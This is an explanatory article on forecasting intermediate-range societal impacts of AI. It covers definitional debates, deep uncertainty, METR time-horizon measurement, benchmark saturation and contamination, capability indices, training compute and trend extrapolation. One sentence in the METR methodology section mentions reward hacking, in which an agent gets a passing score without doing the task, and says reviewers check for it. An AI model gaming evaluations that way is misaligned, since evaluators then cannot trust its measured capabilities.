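# Forecasting Intermediate-Range AI Impacts from Proxies and Trends

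## What intermediate-range AI impacts are and why they are hard to study

Intermediate-range impacts of artificial intelligence (AI) are effects on society that exceed those of today's AI products in scale or scope, and that arise while people still largely build and direct the systems. AI would have such impacts if it coordinated whole markets, took over much of the work of courts and ministries, or displaced a large part of a workforce. Governments, firms and schools already make decisions that depend on whether these things will happen, but nobody can observe them yet. Anyone who makes a claim about them has to reason from test results, growth rates, established facts about how economies behave, or informed judgement.

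*Artificial Intelligence in Strategic Context* (Parson, Re and colleagues, 2019), from a group at the UCLA School of Law, gave the fullest early account of intermediate-range impacts. It observed that most writing on AI's effects dealt with products already on sale or nearly so, covering issues such as liability for self-driving car crashes, algorithmic discrimination and the use of personal data. A smaller part dealt with machines that surpass human intelligence and might threaten human survival. Few people studied the impacts in between. *Artificial Intelligence's Societal Impacts, Governance, and Ethics* (Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte, 2019) attributed this gap to academic habit. Philosophers and technical AI researchers are comfortable with speculation and like the elegant problems that superhuman AI poses, while most other disciplines frown on speculation and keep to what they can observe.

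### Where the range begins and ends

Parson and colleagues define the lower boundary of the intermediate range by who makes a decision. Today's AI is used in decisions that identifiable people and organisations already make. It advises a doctor, replaces a driver, or helps an office sort applications. They regard this fit as a historical accident that reflects what firms can currently sell, and they see no reason for it to last. AI enters the intermediate range when it operates at a greater scale, with accompanying changes in scope, complexity and integration. It might do roughly what a present actor does, but so widely that the effect changes in kind, for instance because the people who used to decide lose their power. It might take control of outcomes that no single actor now decides, such as market prices, and make them deliberate choices. Or it might do things that nobody can do today.

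Navigation apps show how scale alone can change a technology's effect. An app gives each driver the fastest route, but when many drivers take the same recommended short cut, they fill residential streets with traffic. Street planners knew that problem well, but Parson, Fyshe and Lizotte recount that nobody associated it with navigation apps until large numbers of drivers used them.

Human control sets the upper boundary of the intermediate range. Within it, AI "is not self-directed or independently volitional", and people keep substantial control over its development and deployment, though Parson and colleagues concede that the extent of control may be ambiguous in a given application. Their examples include AI that manages economic activity on a larger scale than any present company, and AI that supplants legislative, administrative or judicial decisions. They also include the displacement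 of livelihoods, which is already under way but which greater scale and speed could transform. They do not presume that the effects will be bad, and they argue that early ones should mostly be benefits because buyers choose commercial products voluntarily. This argument weakens as AI moves into areas such as government, where no market connects private choices to the public good.

In *Medium-Term Artificial Intelligence and Society*, Seth Baum (2020) of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute called this a reasonable definition for questions of governance, but found both of its boundaries unclear. He wrote that AI arguably operates at a large scale already, so there may be no clear line in scale between the near term and the medium term. A very advanced AI also need not escape human control, and much of the literature on such systems is about how to keep them under it. The objection about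 scale can be partly answered, because a large number of users does not by itself meet the criterion of Parson and colleagues. A chatbot that helps a hundred million people with separate decisions still fits into existing decisions, unless its answers add up to something that no user chose, as with the navigation apps. The objection about control is harder to answer, because their definition would place a highly capable AI that stayed obedient in the intermediate range, however far it exceeded human ability.

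Baum was interested in a dispute between "presentists", who want attention to go to current AI, and "futurists", who care most about AI with at least human-level general intelligence. His medium-term AI hypothesis is that there is an intermediate period that matters from both points of view. The hypothesis would fail if the medium term were a "dead zone", too opaque for presentists and too insignificant for futurists. Baum reasoned that it is more likely to hold if today's techniques and institutions persist until human-level AI arrives, and he considered four areas on that basis. He found strong support in governance institutions, which tend to outlive the conditions that produced them. For example, the permanent membership of the United Nations Security Council still reflects the outcome of the Second World War. He found some support in military and national security institutions. Cooperation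 among AI developers was ambiguous, and the result for companies depended on whether work towards general AI would be profitable along the way. Baum reached these conclusions by argument, without asking any presentists or futurists for their views, so the hypothesis remains a claim about what they ought to find important.

More fundamentally, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) showed in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that people who use "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four things: how advanced the AI is (capabilities), how far ahead its effects lie (impacts), how well anyone understands those effects (certainty), and how large they are (extremity). Each is a matter of degree, and they can vary independently. For example, an algorithm in use today might entrench inequality for generations, which makes it a current capability with a distant impact. Conflating the four also leads people to rebut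 claims their opponents didn't make. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that superhuman AI could threaten humanity, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni replied with survey data indicating that experts did not expect it soon, although Bostrom's argument had not assumed that it would come soon.

Prunkl and Whittlestone praise Parson and colleagues at UCLA for stating plainly which range they mean. But Parson and colleagues also describe that range as a mixture of time-scale and intensity, and Prunkl and Whittlestone warn against this kind of blend. Scale and human control mark the intermediate range better than dates do, because dates pass. For example, Prunkl and Whittlestone illustrated medium-term impacts with the state of different sectors in five to ten years, a period that began in 2025 if counted from 2020.

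### Deep uncertainty and the problem of timing

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Risk can be calculated by multiplying the probability of an event by the loss if it happens. Choosing a supermarket queue is a problem of this type, because nobody knows which line will move fastest, but experience of queues gives usable odds. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) places deep uncertainty near the other end of the scale from such calculable risks. Deep uncertainty exists where experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, how the parts of a system interact, how probable different developments are, or how to value the outcomes. The book's everyday examples are deciding whom to marry and which profession to choose. There is no record of comparable cases from which to work out the odds, and the person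 choosing may not know what they will want from life in twenty years.

Suppose a ministry has to decide whether to retrain clerical workers before AI displaces them. If this were a matter of risk, officials could multiply the chance of displacement by its cost and compare the result with the price of the courses. They can't do this because economists disagree about the model, specifically whether cheaper clerical work shrinks employment or expands it, and past frequencies don't give the probability of displacement. Citizens also disagree about how bad it is to lose a job when the state replaces the income.

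Parson and colleagues trace the deep uncertainty about AI to two sources. One is the technology, because nobody can confidently predict how fast or in what direction it will advance. Expert opinion on this changes quickly. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that when AI researchers were surveyed in 2022, their median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2060. In a similar survey a year later, it was 2047.

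The other source is the response of people and institutions: what they use the new capabilities for, how they adjust, and how well governments manage the results. Forecasts of this response can be badly wrong even when the technology develops as expected. Before the Channel Tunnel opened in 1994, most studies of its prospects left out competition from low-cost airlines and price changes by ferry operators. Marchau and colleagues report that twenty years later the tunnel still carried fewer passengers than forecast, which devastated the project's finances. With AI, the two sources also affect each other, because developers change their systems in response to how people use them. Forecasters therefore cannot predict the technology first and the social response afterwards.

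When a technology's effects are hard to foresee, waiting for them to appear makes the technology harder to control, as the British scholar David Collingridge explained in 1980. While a technology is young, society can still change its course, but too little is known about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Firms have invested in the technology by then, users have built habits around it, and both will defend it.

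*Social Control of Technological Risks* (Parson, 2016) examines several decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that Collingridge's dilemma is more serious for some technologies than for others. This history refutes a literal reading of the dilemma, which would make all control of technology futile. Regulators have done well where a new technology causes harm by familiar physical routes. They acted on car pollution only after millions of dirty cars were on the roads, but the pollutants were measurable and regulators eventually controlled them. In Parson's account, they have also done well with civil aviation and nuclear power, where knowledge of rare disasters is poor but a small number of competent organisations can build in layers of precaution. The hard cases are technologies whose effects depend mostly on how people behave, and technologies so loosely defined that one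 name covers many different things. Parson places AI in the second group. Intermediate-range impacts face both difficulties, because they by definition involve large changes in who decides what and so also depend heavily on behaviour.

Even weak evidence about the future is worth having in this situation, since it may arrive while changing course is still easy. But Collingridge did not rely on foresight alone. His remedies include keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

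### Proxies, trends and mechanisms

Parson and colleagues argue that because nobody can observe the future directly, researchers can only study it through proxies, trends, and lasting relationships that are observable today or in the historical record. Any useful claim about the future therefore requires speculation, which must be constrained by present knowledge. They propose studying the decisions that shape AI and the actors who make them. They add that structured methods can help but do not overcome deep uncertainty. These methods include scenario exercises and robust decision-making, which looks for policies that do acceptably in many possible futures.

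A proxy is something measurable now that stands in for something nobody can observe. One example is the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. In December 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of nearly five hours at a 50 percent success rate. Sarma and colleagues cite this estimate as a sign of the pace of progress. The test tasks stand in for an AI's ability to carry out long stretches of real work, and the inference holds only as far as the tasks resemble that work.

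A trend is the past path of a measured quantity, and extrapolating it means forecasting that the path will continue. Epoch AI, a research group, found in 2024 that the computing power used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. Three more years of fourfold growth would multiply it by 64, and three of fivefold growth by 125. The low and high ends of that estimate therefore lead to forecasts that differ by almost a factor of two after three years, even if the growth continues. Extrapolation is easy because it doesn't require knowing why the quantity grows, but for the same reason the forecaster may get no warning when the cause of the growth stops.

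A mechanism is a causal relationship that people expect to hold in the future as it did in the past. According to Parson, drivers whose cars use less fuel per mile tend to drive more miles, which undoes up to a third of the saving. Economists call this a rebound effect. By the same mechanism, people may file more legal complaints if AI makes them cheap to draft, so the work of courts might grow even as each document takes less labour. A mechanism gives the forecaster a reason for the prediction that can still hold when a trend breaks. But it is much easier to predict the direction of a change from a mechanism than its size or date, and other mechanisms may push the opposite way.

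Disciplined speculation uses such relationships to test an imagined future. Parson (2020), in *Max*, works through a long thought experiment in which an AI called Max runs an entire economy. Planned economies of the twentieth century failed at this, and one classic explanation is that no planner could gather and process enough information. Parson assumes that Max has unlimited computing power, so he doesn't need to forecast hardware, but he doesn't assume unlimited data or a population free of ordinary motives. If Max sets production quantities, it still runs into trouble, because the people who carry out the plan have their own interests, which no amount of computation removes. Max could avoid that trouble by leaving markets in place and adjusting prices with taxes and subsidies, for example by charging for pollution. The exercise gives a reason, based on what is already known about incentives,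 to doubt one version of the future more than another, though it produces no date or probability.

### From capability to transformation

Much confusion about AI forecasts comes from skipping the steps between a test result and a transformed society. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. Capability arrives when a system can first do something, probably inside the company that developed it. Deployment follows when firms and individuals build that capability into widely used products and routines. Societal transformation begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become measurable at a significant scale.

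Sarma and colleagues point out that a computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be right. They use AGI to mean AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. The computer scientist is predicting when that capability will arrive and the economist when it will transform labour, so fifteen years of slow adoption would make the two forecasts consistent.

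Something similar turns up within a single group. AI researchers surveyed in 2023 gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap may reflect the time they think society would need to put the machines to work. But Sarma and colleagues also list the gap among the effects of wording, and they note that different phrasings of the same question can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years. The survey alone cannot show whether the researchers had a considered view that adoption would be slow or answered inconsistently.

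Past technologies give mixed guidance on how long the steps take. When American factories adopted electricity, productivity gains across the sector lagged the first installations by two to four decades. Software can spread much faster. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI might help to speed its own adoption. But reorganising a hospital or a tax office around a new tool takes far longer than opening an account. Intermediate-range impacts mostly occur during that slower process, and the number of users is weak evidence of its pace.

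The evidence is spread unevenly along this chain. Sarma and colleagues observe that most forecasting methods aim at capability and few aim directly at deployment or transformation. How much that matters depends on the decision. A few people can do harm with a dangerous capability, such as cyberattack, before it is widely used, so security agencies have reason to act on capability evidence alone. Labour and education ministries can wait for effects to appear in the economy, which gives them more time to observe and adjust, provided that the effects do not arrive faster than the statistics.

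## Capability tests and computing power as proxies

Most figures on the pace of AI progress measure either how well systems do on tests or how much computing power developers used to train them. The best-known test measure is METR's time horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, the statisticians Nguyen and Fithian (2026) credit METR's time horizon chart with helping to prompt calls for a slowdown in AI development, including from Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Producing each point on that chart takes many steps of measurement and estimation.

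### How METR measures a time horizon

METR begins with a suite of 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has written instructions and a program that scores the result as pass or fail. METR hires skilled professionals and times their attempts, typically about four per task, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. (The geometric mean of 30 minutes and two hours is one hour.) According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR has no usable timings for 29 percent of the tasks, often because too few people succeeded, and relies on an expert's estimate instead.

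METR then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model connected to tools that let it run programs and react to the results. The agent usually gets six to eight attempts at each task. Reviewers check suspicious successes for reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the task.

The result is a table of success rates at different task lengths. Here is an invented example for an imaginary model:

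| Human time for the task | Successes in 20 runs | Success rate | Rate on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 19 | 95% | 94% |
| 15 minutes | 16 | 80% | 81% |
| 1 hour | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 4 | 20% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 5% | 5% |

METR fits a logistic curve to such results. This is an S-shaped curve that starts near 100 percent for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones. If *t* is the human time for a task, the curve is:

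success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

The number *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, because the formula gives one half when *t* equals *h*. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve uses the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to four counts as the same step as going from four to sixteen. METR's software finds the values of *h* and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, giving less weight to each task from a large family of similar tasks.

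For the imaginary model, the best fit has *h* at 60 minutes and β at about 1.04. The 80 percent horizon, where the same curve passes through 80 percent, is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), or 16 minutes. The gap between the two horizons can be much wider for real models. Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, had a 50 percent horizon of about 12 hours but an 80 percent horizon of a little over one hour. The 80 percent horizon matters more to anyone who wants to hand work to an AI without checking it.

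METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page where it publishes the results, explains how to interpret time horizons, which are often misread. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the AI has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are for someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who has to learn the context from the instructions. An experienced employee who already knows the project would often need less time.

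### What METR has found so far

When METR published its first results in March 2025, the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026 it released a revised suite, described in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, with 228 tasks instead of 170 and 31 tasks of eight hours or more instead of 14. It re-tested 14 models. Some of the estimates moved a good deal:

| Model | First suite (minutes) | Revised suite (minutes) | Confidence interval, revised suite |
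|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original version) | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | 74 to 201 |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

The doubling time over the whole period stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds to seven months. This agreement with the earlier estimate is weaker evidence than it seems, because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023 instead of re-testing them. For models since 2023, the doubling time fell to 131 days, or about 4.3 months.

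About half of the difference between the doubling times of seven months and 4.3 months comes from leaving out the early years, since the first suite already gave 165 days for models since 2023. The other half comes from changing the tasks, which lowered the estimates for old models and raised them for new ones. METR thinks the added tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the original ones. The two figures therefore don't show that AI progress sped up by that much between the two publications, though people sometimes quote them as if they did. The part that comes from leaving out the early years may well be a real acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found a clear speed-up in several measures, at about the time in 2024 when companies began to release reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

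Another METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November 2026, added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the earlier suite. According to press coverage summarised in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Differences in doubling time compound, so in a year the horizon grows by a factor of about 3.6 if it doubles every 196 days, about 7 if every 131 days, and about 10 if every 3.6 months.

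The update also added open-ended tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on these. For one task, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that the staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. However, Faisal writes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, when a year earlier it had placed every model clearly below. Because there are so few judgement tasks, and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates, nobody can yet say how fast this kind of ability is growing. It may matter more for intermediate-range impacts than ability on checkable tasks, since courts and ministries mostly handle questions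 whose answers no program can check.

### What happens when models reach the end of the suite

A test saturates when systems do so well on it that it no longer separates them. Saturation makes a time horizon unreliable even before any system scores 100 percent. Suppose a successor to the imaginary model above passes 20, 20, 19, 17 and 14 of the 20 runs in the five rows. It succeeds more than half the time even on the 16-hour tasks, so the 50 percent point lies beyond all the data. The fitted curve still puts that point at about 37 hours. But if the successor had passed 12 of the longest runs instead of 14, a difference of two runs in a hundred, the estimate would be more than a third lower, at about 23 hours.

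This happened with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour estimate. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally and put more trust in a simpler count. Of 19 software tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. The lengths of the long tasks are also doubtful, because METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in its January suite. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

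A month later, before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks and found that the suite could no longer set any upper limit on the model's capability. METR judged that the model was probably a "roughly on-trend" advance and likely could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend for earlier models and on a small amount of information from Anthropic. That was a sensible way to assess one model, but because it relied on the trend, the assessment is not new evidence that the trend continued.

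Statistical choices also matter more near the end of the suite. In a March 2026 research note, METR examined how much they affected the results, after finding that its software had wrongly included a penalty that made all the curves slightly too shallow. Removing the penalty cut the 50 percent horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent.

Failing very easy tasks can raise a model's estimated 50 percent horizon, according to the note. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, but models occasionally fail them. The curve has to flatten to fit those failures, so it reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's 50 percent horizon dropped from 12 hours to nine, although the altered record was strictly better than the real one. With other reasonable curves, the 50 percent horizons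 of recent models fell by up to 35 percent and the 80 percent horizons rose by as much as 100 percent.

Errors in the human times also tend to make models look better than they are. METR found that 80 percent of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are likely to be partly the result of overestimation, so a model that passes those tasks gets too much credit. Correcting for this might cut the horizons of leading models by about 30 percent, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60 percent. It considered task selection a bigger problem than any of these choices, since a different selection could often halve or double the result.

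Some corrections raise the time horizons instead. METR averages the times of only the successful human attempts, and people who fail a task would presumably have needed longer to finish it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A consistent error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

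The doubling time is so much steadier because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. At a doubling time of 131 days, even an error of a factor of 2.3 corresponds to only about five months of progress. So the time horizon is much better evidence of how fast models are improving at these tasks than of what a particular model can do. An error that grows with task length, however, would change the slope. For example, if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easier ones, and the true doubling time would be shorter. ErnestScribbler could not test this and asked METR for the data.

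Adding longer tasks delays saturation but creates a conceptual problem. METR wants each task to be a single coherent piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra points out that most human projects become easier to divide as they get longer. Fixing one bug is hard to divide, but a month of software development is mostly a collection of smaller jobs. In an extreme case, AI agents that can handle 80-hour tasks could make progress on a project of any size, with some agents managing the others, and a longer horizon would add nothing. Cotra doubts this would fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole, but she expects it might work for a surprisingly large class of software projects. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large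 team would need.

### Saturation, contamination and validity in other benchmarks

Other benchmarks, or standard tests for AI models, have the same problem, often sooner. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) observe that a benchmark can compare models only while their scores are in the middle range, since bad and terrible models both get zero, and good and excellent ones both get full marks. Models improve quickly, so they don't stay in that range for long.

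Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions from many disciplines, shows how short that time can be. When Phan and colleagues introduced it in *Humanity's Last Exam* (January 2025), the best model scored 8 percent on the full set. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools, though the tools may account for part of the gain. The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, have issued a refined version of 1,000 questions, HLE-Diamond, but it did not add much room for higher scores. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 percent on it in tests that the firm Artificial Analysis published in October 2026, in *Announcing Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5*.

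Replacing a saturated benchmark costs more each time, because the new questions have to be hard for the latest models and somebody has to establish how well people do on them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, cost $100,000 to make. When no test is hard enough, assessments rely on expert judgement rather than measurement. In an example from the same essay, researchers themselves judged, perhaps correctly, that Claude could not fully replace an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic.

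Tests can also be contaminated, meaning that their questions or answers find their way into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. METR keeps about 85 percent of its tasks private for this reason, which also let it check for contamination. When it excluded the public tasks, most models' 50 percent horizons changed by only 5 to 10 percent, but that of Opus 4.6 fell by 40 percent, from about 12 hours to just over seven. METR concluded that this drop probably shows how much a few tasks can sway the result, rather than contamination. Almost the whole difference came from a handful of public tasks in which the agent has to optimise a piece of AI software, and Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other optimisation tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks.

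The hardest question about any benchmark is its validity, the psychologists' term for whether it measures what people want to know. Scores have no natural unit. On a logistic curve, the same improvement in ability that raises one model's score from 50 to 73 percent would raise another's from 95 to only 98. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* concludes that no existing measure of AI capability works like a thermometer, on which each degree is the same amount of extra heat. If that is right, even a perfectly exponential chart doesn't show that capability itself is growing exponentially.

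Time horizons are measured in real units, minutes and hours, but Nguyen and Fithian found that a minute of human time doesn't always represent the same amount of difficulty. They re-estimated the results for 26 AI systems with a more flexible curve and found that tasks that take humans two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian question the assumption that each doubling represents equal progress, though they do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

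A benchmark's makers also tend to pick tasks that a computer can score, because these are cheap to run thousands of times. Automatic scoring makes a task easy to train on as well, because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and is rewarded for success, works best where a program can check each attempt. Epoch AI therefore cautions that the acceleration it found may be limited to programming, mathematics and similar subjects. Benchmarks are thus concentrated in the areas where AI is likely to improve fastest, which is a serious problem for anyone using them as a proxy.

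METR had some evidence of this from the start. Its original paper rated tasks for "messiness", meaning features that make them more like real work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in that paper succeeded at more than 30 percent of the messier half, and argues that this should have been the headline result. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the figure is no guide to current models' abilities, but it shows how much a headline can depend on which half of the tasks people look at. METR has since found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

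### Composite indices

A single benchmark stops distinguishing between models once they all score near the maximum, so researchers at Epoch AI have tried to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI uses item-response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers at the same time.

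To see how tests can be joined, suppose model A scores 50 percent on an easy test and model B scores 88 percent. If scores follow a standard logistic curve, B is two units more able than A. A year later, B scores 12 percent on a much harder test and a new model, C, scores 50 percent, which puts C two units above B. C is therefore four units above A, although the two have never taken the same test. Giving them the same test would have helped little, since A would have scored about 2 percent on the hard test and C about 98 percent on the easy one. Model B can link the tests because neither of its scores is too close to 0 or 100 percent. Dozens of models and benchmarks provide many such links, so the index can continue after individual tests have saturated.

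As Nguyen and Fithian note, ECI scores are harder to interpret than hours of human work because the ECI isn't tied to anything outside the tests. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compared leading models, and GPT-6 Astra came first with 166 points, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 with 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 162. These scores don't show what work Astra could do that the others could not.

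The calculation also treats ability as a single quantity, and Lee's more detailed results show the limits of this. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1 with 167. The overall ranking therefore depends on how many benchmarks of each type the index contains. This matters little for tracking the general pace of progress, because new models tend to be better at both. But someone forecasting AI's effects on accountants or judges would need an index built from tasks like theirs, and a general one may be a poor substitute.

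### Training compute and algorithmic efficiency

Forecasters have also used inputs to AI systems as proxies. One is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Because it is a physical count with no maximum, it cannot saturate as a test score can, and it allows comparisons between systems from different decades that share no tests. Companies also have to order chips and build data centres well in advance, which gives outsiders some warning of future training runs.

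Compute appealed as a proxy partly because it seemed to predict performance. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) showed that a language model's errors in predicting text fell smoothly as its developers used more compute, more data and larger models. Outsiders could estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers) by the number of fragments of training text, then by about six. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. Lawmakers liked having a number they could write into law. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

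A given amount of compute achieves more over time, though, because developers find better model designs, data and training methods. Ho and colleagues used the framework behind the ECI to estimate that this algorithmic efficiency was improving about sixfold a year. On that estimate, a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today would need about a sixth of that next year and less than 3 × 10²⁴ the year after. A fixed legal threshold would by then miss models it was meant to catch. The falling requirement also matters for intermediate-range impacts because many more firms and governments become able to build a capability that only the richest companies can build now.

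Epoch AI earlier estimated that training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. If that rate and the efficiency rate held at once, their combined effect would be roughly equivalent to multiplying compute by 24 to 30 each year. Efficiency would account for slightly more than half of that growth on a logarithmic scale, so a forecaster who tracked only compute would miss that share.

The actual imbalance may be greater. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Kaplan added that public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high.

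Companies now rarely publish the size of their leading models or the amount of training data, so outsiders have to estimate both. Kaplan's statement is the best available evidence on how accurate those estimates are, though it covers only one company. If outsiders overestimated every model by the same factor, their figures for the yearly growth of compute would still be right. If they overestimated recent models by more than older ones, perhaps because they assumed that better models needed more compute, then compute has grown more slowly than they thought and efficiency has improved faster, so the sixfold estimate would be too low.

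Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because developers need it for the experiments that lead to better methods. The compute used to train a single model doesn't include those experiments, so a company's total stock of chips may be a better guide to its future progress than the size of its latest training run. A shortage of chips could also slow algorithmic progress.

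## How far a trend can be extended

METR's time horizon is the most common starting point for extrapolating AI progress, because it has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

### The arithmetic of extrapolation

Exponential extrapolation needs only a starting value and a doubling time:

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

Here H₀ is the starting value, d is the doubling time in months, and H(t) is the forecast for t months later. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late November 2025, had a 50 percent time horizon of about five hours. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2019 is seven months. At that rate, the horizon would double 1.86 times in the 13 months to the end of 2026 and reach about 18 hours. At METR's estimate of 4.3 months for models since 2023, it would reach about 41 hours.

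| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4.3 months | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 18 hours | 41 hours | 2.2 |
| End of 2027 | 59 hours | 281 hours | 4.7 |
| End of 2028 | 195 hours | 1,950 hours | 10 |

A full-time employee works roughly 2,000 hours a year, so one forecast for the end of 2028 corresponds to about five weeks of work and the other to about a year. A modest difference in slope leads to a tenfold difference between the forecasts in just over three years.

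Analysts can get a different slope from the same chart by choosing a different starting date. When METR counted only models released since 2024, the doubling time fell to 89 days, which would give more than 30,000 hours by the end of 2028. Even with a 2023 start, the confidence interval for the doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days, so the forecast for the end of 2028 could be anywhere from about 640 to about 7,400 hours.

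An error in the starting value matters less, because it shifts every forecast by the same factor. For Opus 4.5, the confidence interval extends about a factor of two in either direction.

### How errors grow with distance

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far such forecasts are likely to miss. They studied the cost of technologies, many of which get cheaper by a roughly constant percentage each year. They model the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

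this year's log cost = last year's log cost + drift + shock

The drift is the average yearly change, and the shock is a random change whose effect is permanent. METR instead fits a straight line to the logarithms, which treats each departure from the trend as temporary. In a random walk, a technology that gets ahead of its trend doesn't tend to fall back, so the best forecast starts from the latest value rather than from the line.

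Suppose a forecaster has m past yearly changes and looks τ years ahead. The shocks still to come add up, which contributes an amount proportional to τ to the expected squared error. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from limited data, and repeats any mistake in it every year, which contributes τ²/m. The full formula is:

mean squared error = K² × (m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, and the fraction accounts for K being an estimate. When τ exceeds m, uncertainty about the drift contributes more to the forecast error than future shocks do.

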